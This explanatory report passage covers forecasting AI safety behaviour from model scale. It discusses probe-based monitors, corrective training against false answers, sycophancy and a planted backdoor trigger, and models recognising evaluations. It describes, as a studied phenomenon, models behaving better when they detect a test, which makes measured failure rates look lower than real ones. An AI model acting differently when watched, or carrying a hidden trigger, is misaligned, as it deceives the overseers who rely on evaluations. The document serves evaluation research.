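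The flat trends are weak evidence about frontier models. The largest training run used about 1/4,000 of BLOOM's training compute, and small models may be unable to form plans that count as scheming. Agreeing with a statement in a multiple-choice question is also different from acting on it. All the models were base models, and Held and colleagues leave the effect of post-training to future work.

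Two of their side experiments matter for choosing a scale variable or a test format. In the first, they measured how well models predict different national varieties of English. Enlarging the model changed the gaps between countries, but training a model of fixed size on more text left them almost unchanged. Two models trained with equal compute can therefore differ in these gaps, depending on how their developers divided it between model size and training text. In the second experiment, on MMLU, compute explained 28% of the variation in loss when the models were scored on the letter of the answer, and 61% when they were scored on the letter and the full text of the option. So a metric that seems not to follow scale may need a better scoring method.

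### Planning a monitor for a larger model

The probes that Wu and Wei studied follow scale more closely than most safety metrics, and their work shows how a developer could plan with such a law. A developer who wants a more accurate probe can move to a larger model or collect more labels, meaning examples marked as harmful or harmless. For a model with $N$ billion parameters and $D$ labels, the predicted error is

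$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $E(N)$ is the power law for the lowest error a model of size $N$ can reach, 0.5 is the error from guessing, and $B$ is a fitted constant. With few labels, the fraction is close to 1 and the probe does little better than guessing. With more labels, the error approaches $E(N)$, and larger models need fewer labels to get close to it.

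In one case, Wu and Wei had results for Qwen2.5 models up to 7 billion parameters, with up to 10,000 labels each, and wanted to reduce the error to 0.13. The law predicted that this would take 14,900 labels on the 7-billion model or 7,230 on the 14-billion model. The product of parameters and labels was slightly lower for the larger model, and later measurements confirmed that choice. Across 45 such decisions, the law identified the option with the lower product 73% of the time, compared with 58% for the best of four alternative rules.

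The law had the same form in all five model families, but its slope differed. On the task of telling true statements from false ones, doubling the model's size multiplied the probe's error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3, with the other three families in between. A tenfold increase in size would cut the error by 60% in Qwen3.5 and 21% in Ministral-3. Some of this spread may be noise, because the study included only three sizes of Ministral-3 and two of OLMo-3. All 20 models were base models, so the study doesn't show how post-training affects the slopes.

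### How much correction larger models need

A behaviour can become more common as models get larger and still be easy to correct. In a single-author preprint, Canale reports a pilot study that measured both how a behaviour's frequency changes with scale and how easily it can be corrected. He publicly registered his analysis plan beforehand, which limited his freedom to choose a flattering analysis later.

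The pilot gave the seven Qwen2.5 base models the same corrective training, which updated only a small set of added weights. After every few dozen examples, each model answered two-choice questions it had not been trained on. The pilot measured how many examples each model needed to reach a fixed target: at most 10% false answers, at most 5% risky answers to questions about dispositions such as seeking power, or at most 55% agreement with the user's stated view. The model also had to keep its MMLU score within two points of its starting value.

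The compute used per training example is proportional to model size, so if every size needs the same number of examples, total compute grows with size with an exponent of 1. Canale classified compute as growing more slowly than size only if the whole confidence interval for the exponent lay below 0.9. The intervals are wider than usual so that the 95% confidence applies to all of the pilot's analyses jointly.

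| Behaviour | Rate before correction | Exponent of compute (interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% falling to 12% with size | -0.05 (-0.58 to 0.33) | slower than size |
| Risky stated dispositions | 37% to 48%, no clear trend | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | slower than size |
| Sycophancy | 61% rising to 96% with size | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | undetermined |

A fourth experiment planted a backdoor, a hidden instruction to give a hostile reply whenever a trigger appears, in five models with up to 14 billion parameters. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size, but the exponent's interval was -0.15 to 2.17. When the trainer didn't know the trigger, 4,096 examples removed the backdoor in only one of the five models, and this result was also undetermined.

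The two favourable verdicts need qualifying. For false answers, larger models started much closer to the target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and its interval reached 1.00, too high to support the favourable verdict. The exponents also rose towards the top of the size range, as they would for a sum of power laws. At 72 billion parameters, the estimated local exponents were 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for dispositions, both with wide intervals. A replication on Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters gave the same two verdicts, but the verdict for dispositions depended on the smallest model. Without it, the exponent was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

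The sycophancy result shows the risk of doing too few training runs on the largest model. The registered plan included one run at 72 billion parameters and three at every other size. That single run reached the target only at the largest amount of training, which made the training required seem to rise sharply. Two runs added after the registered ones reached it after 128 to 256 examples, within the range predicted from the smaller models. With them included, the exponent for models of 7 billion parameters and above fell from 1.22 to 0.93. The exponent over all sizes became 0.83 and was still undetermined.

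The 2,000 sycophancy test items also came from only 55 questions, each combined with many invented users. When Canale resampled the questions, that alone gave the exponent a standard deviation of 0.18. The pilot and the study by Held and colleagues both used Anthropic's generated questions, so any flaw in those questions could affect both. Neither study predicts the behaviour of a current frontier model, and Canale does not claim otherwise.

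### Trends over time

Developers often don't disclose the size of their models, but release date is a poor substitute for scale because a trend over time combines the effects of more compute, better data, new training methods and better tools. If scores rise in a year when training compute grows tenfold, the compute could account for all of the rise, some of it or none. An evaluator therefore can't use the trend to predict what a larger model trained with today's methods would do.

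A trend can also break when methods improve faster than before. The UK AI Security Institute tracks a dangerous capability, how well AI systems carry out cyber tasks on their own, and models released in 2026 exceeded its earlier trend. Testing more of the older models would have made the estimate of that trend more precise, but it wouldn't have shown that the trend was about to change. Only results from newer models could show that, as with the capability boundaries that Zhang and colleagues saw drift on mathematics.

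### When models can tell that they are being tested

Models that behave better when they recognise a test can distort a scaling trend as well as a single score. Suppose models of every size fail on 20% of prompts in ordinary use but never fail when they recognise a test. If the 1-, 10- and 100-billion-parameter models recognise 10%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts, their measured failure rates are 18%, 12% and 6%. A line fitted to the log-odds of these rates predicts 3.5% for the 1,000-billion-parameter target, although its failure rate in ordinary use is 20%.

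Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that evaluation awareness rises with model size, following a power law. They tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they built probes to separate test prompts from ordinary ones and used the one from its best layer. They measured how far that probe's AUROC was from 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

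However, they left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because of suspected contamination (the models might have been trained on benchmark questions). The paper's appendix shows that the Qwen models did not follow the trend. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen models. In six Qwen2.5 models, the AUROC rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In three Gemma 2 models, it fell steadily with size, from 0.76 to 0.59. Two checks for memorised questions found no sign of contamination, though they couldn't rule out that the models had been trained on text about AI testing more generally.

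The test has 400 prompts, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.025. The drop between the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models is probably real, but the difference between 0.75 at 14 billion and 0.73 at 32 billion could easily be noise. Test recognition probably differs by model family, with no single law describing it. Both studies used open models that are weaker than current frontier systems.

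A probe also shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. Manek asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test. The probe on Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUROC, 0.87, but the model got only 51% of its readable answers right. Gemma 2 2B got 77% right, while the 27B version got 51%. Chaudhary and colleagues say their law could help forecast deceptive behaviour, but they didn't measure whether any model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

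Canale recommends varying how much the prompts look like a test and reporting the difference in scores. An evaluator could do this at every model size and check whether the difference grows with size. The check fails if a model recognises both versions as tests, which is most likely for the strongest models.

A test can also stop being informative without any such recognition, because it covers only the failures its writers anticipated. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed test predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of attack prompts. A stronger model may pass all of these tests and still fail in ways that weaker models could not.

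### Testing for differences other than scale

An evaluator who records each model's post-training can include it in the regression:

$$y = a + b\,x + c\,z + d\,x z.$$

Here $z$ is 1 for models with the target's kind of post-training and 0 for the others. The term $c$ moves the line up or down, and $d$ changes its slope. Suppose the evaluator tests four models at each of the three sizes, two with the target's post-training and two without. If post-training only moves the line up or down ($d = 0$), estimating $c$ raises the variance at the target slightly, from $0.58s^2$ to $0.67s^2$. If the slope changes too, only the six models with the target's post-training can inform the prediction, and the variance doubles to $1.17s^2$.

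The cyberattack results from Ren and colleagues suggest that the slope often changes. When it does, spending the whole budget on models with the target's post-training is better, if the developer can apply that post-training to smaller models, as Canale did with his corrective training. The developer can't do this before deciding how to train the target. Describing post-training with a single number is also crude, since two companies' "safety training" may have little in common.

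Testing several families shows how much slopes vary, but adding more families doesn't reduce that variation. The five slopes that Wu and Wei measured for true and false statements have a standard deviation of about 0.12 in the exponent, so an evaluator who applied the average slope to a new family would typically misjudge the effect of a tenfold increase in size by about a third. Testing smaller models from the target's own family is more useful, when they exist. Otherwise, the spread between families at least gives a realistic error range.

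Back-testing checks the whole procedure, including the assumption that nothing but scale changes. The evaluator uses only the models available at some past date to predict the result for a later, larger model, then compares the prediction with the actual result. The method has to be one the evaluator could have chosen at that date. If the evaluator picks the curve or the items after seeing the later results, the errors will look too small.

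Wu and Wei predicted the next model size in each family, and their success rate depended on how many sizes they had already tested. On Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 of the actual value when the fit used three sizes, and 10 of 12 were when it used six. Each prediction stayed within one family of base models, so the errors don't include the effect of a new generation or new post-training.

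Forecasters can also use past errors to widen the interval around a new prediction. Suppose back-tests show that a new generation shifts the log-odds of failure by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. With nine large and three small models and $s = 0.5$, the standard error from the regression is 0.29. Adding the two variances gives a combined standard error of 0.58, and the range around a predicted failure rate of 5% grows from 2.9%–8.6% to 1.6%–14%. Testing more models of the old generation would reduce only the regression's standard error.

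An evaluator rarely has enough generations to estimate that shift well. A simpler rule is to use the largest past error as the margin. If the past errors and the next one all come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so after $k$ back-tests the next error exceeds the margin with probability

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

With three past generations, that is 25%. Getting it down to 5% takes 19 generations, far more than any developer has released. Predicting 20 benchmarks for one new generation doesn't solve this, because a change in training methods can shift all of them at once. The rule also assumes the next generation differs from the last about as much as earlier generations differed from each other, and a new training method can break that assumption.
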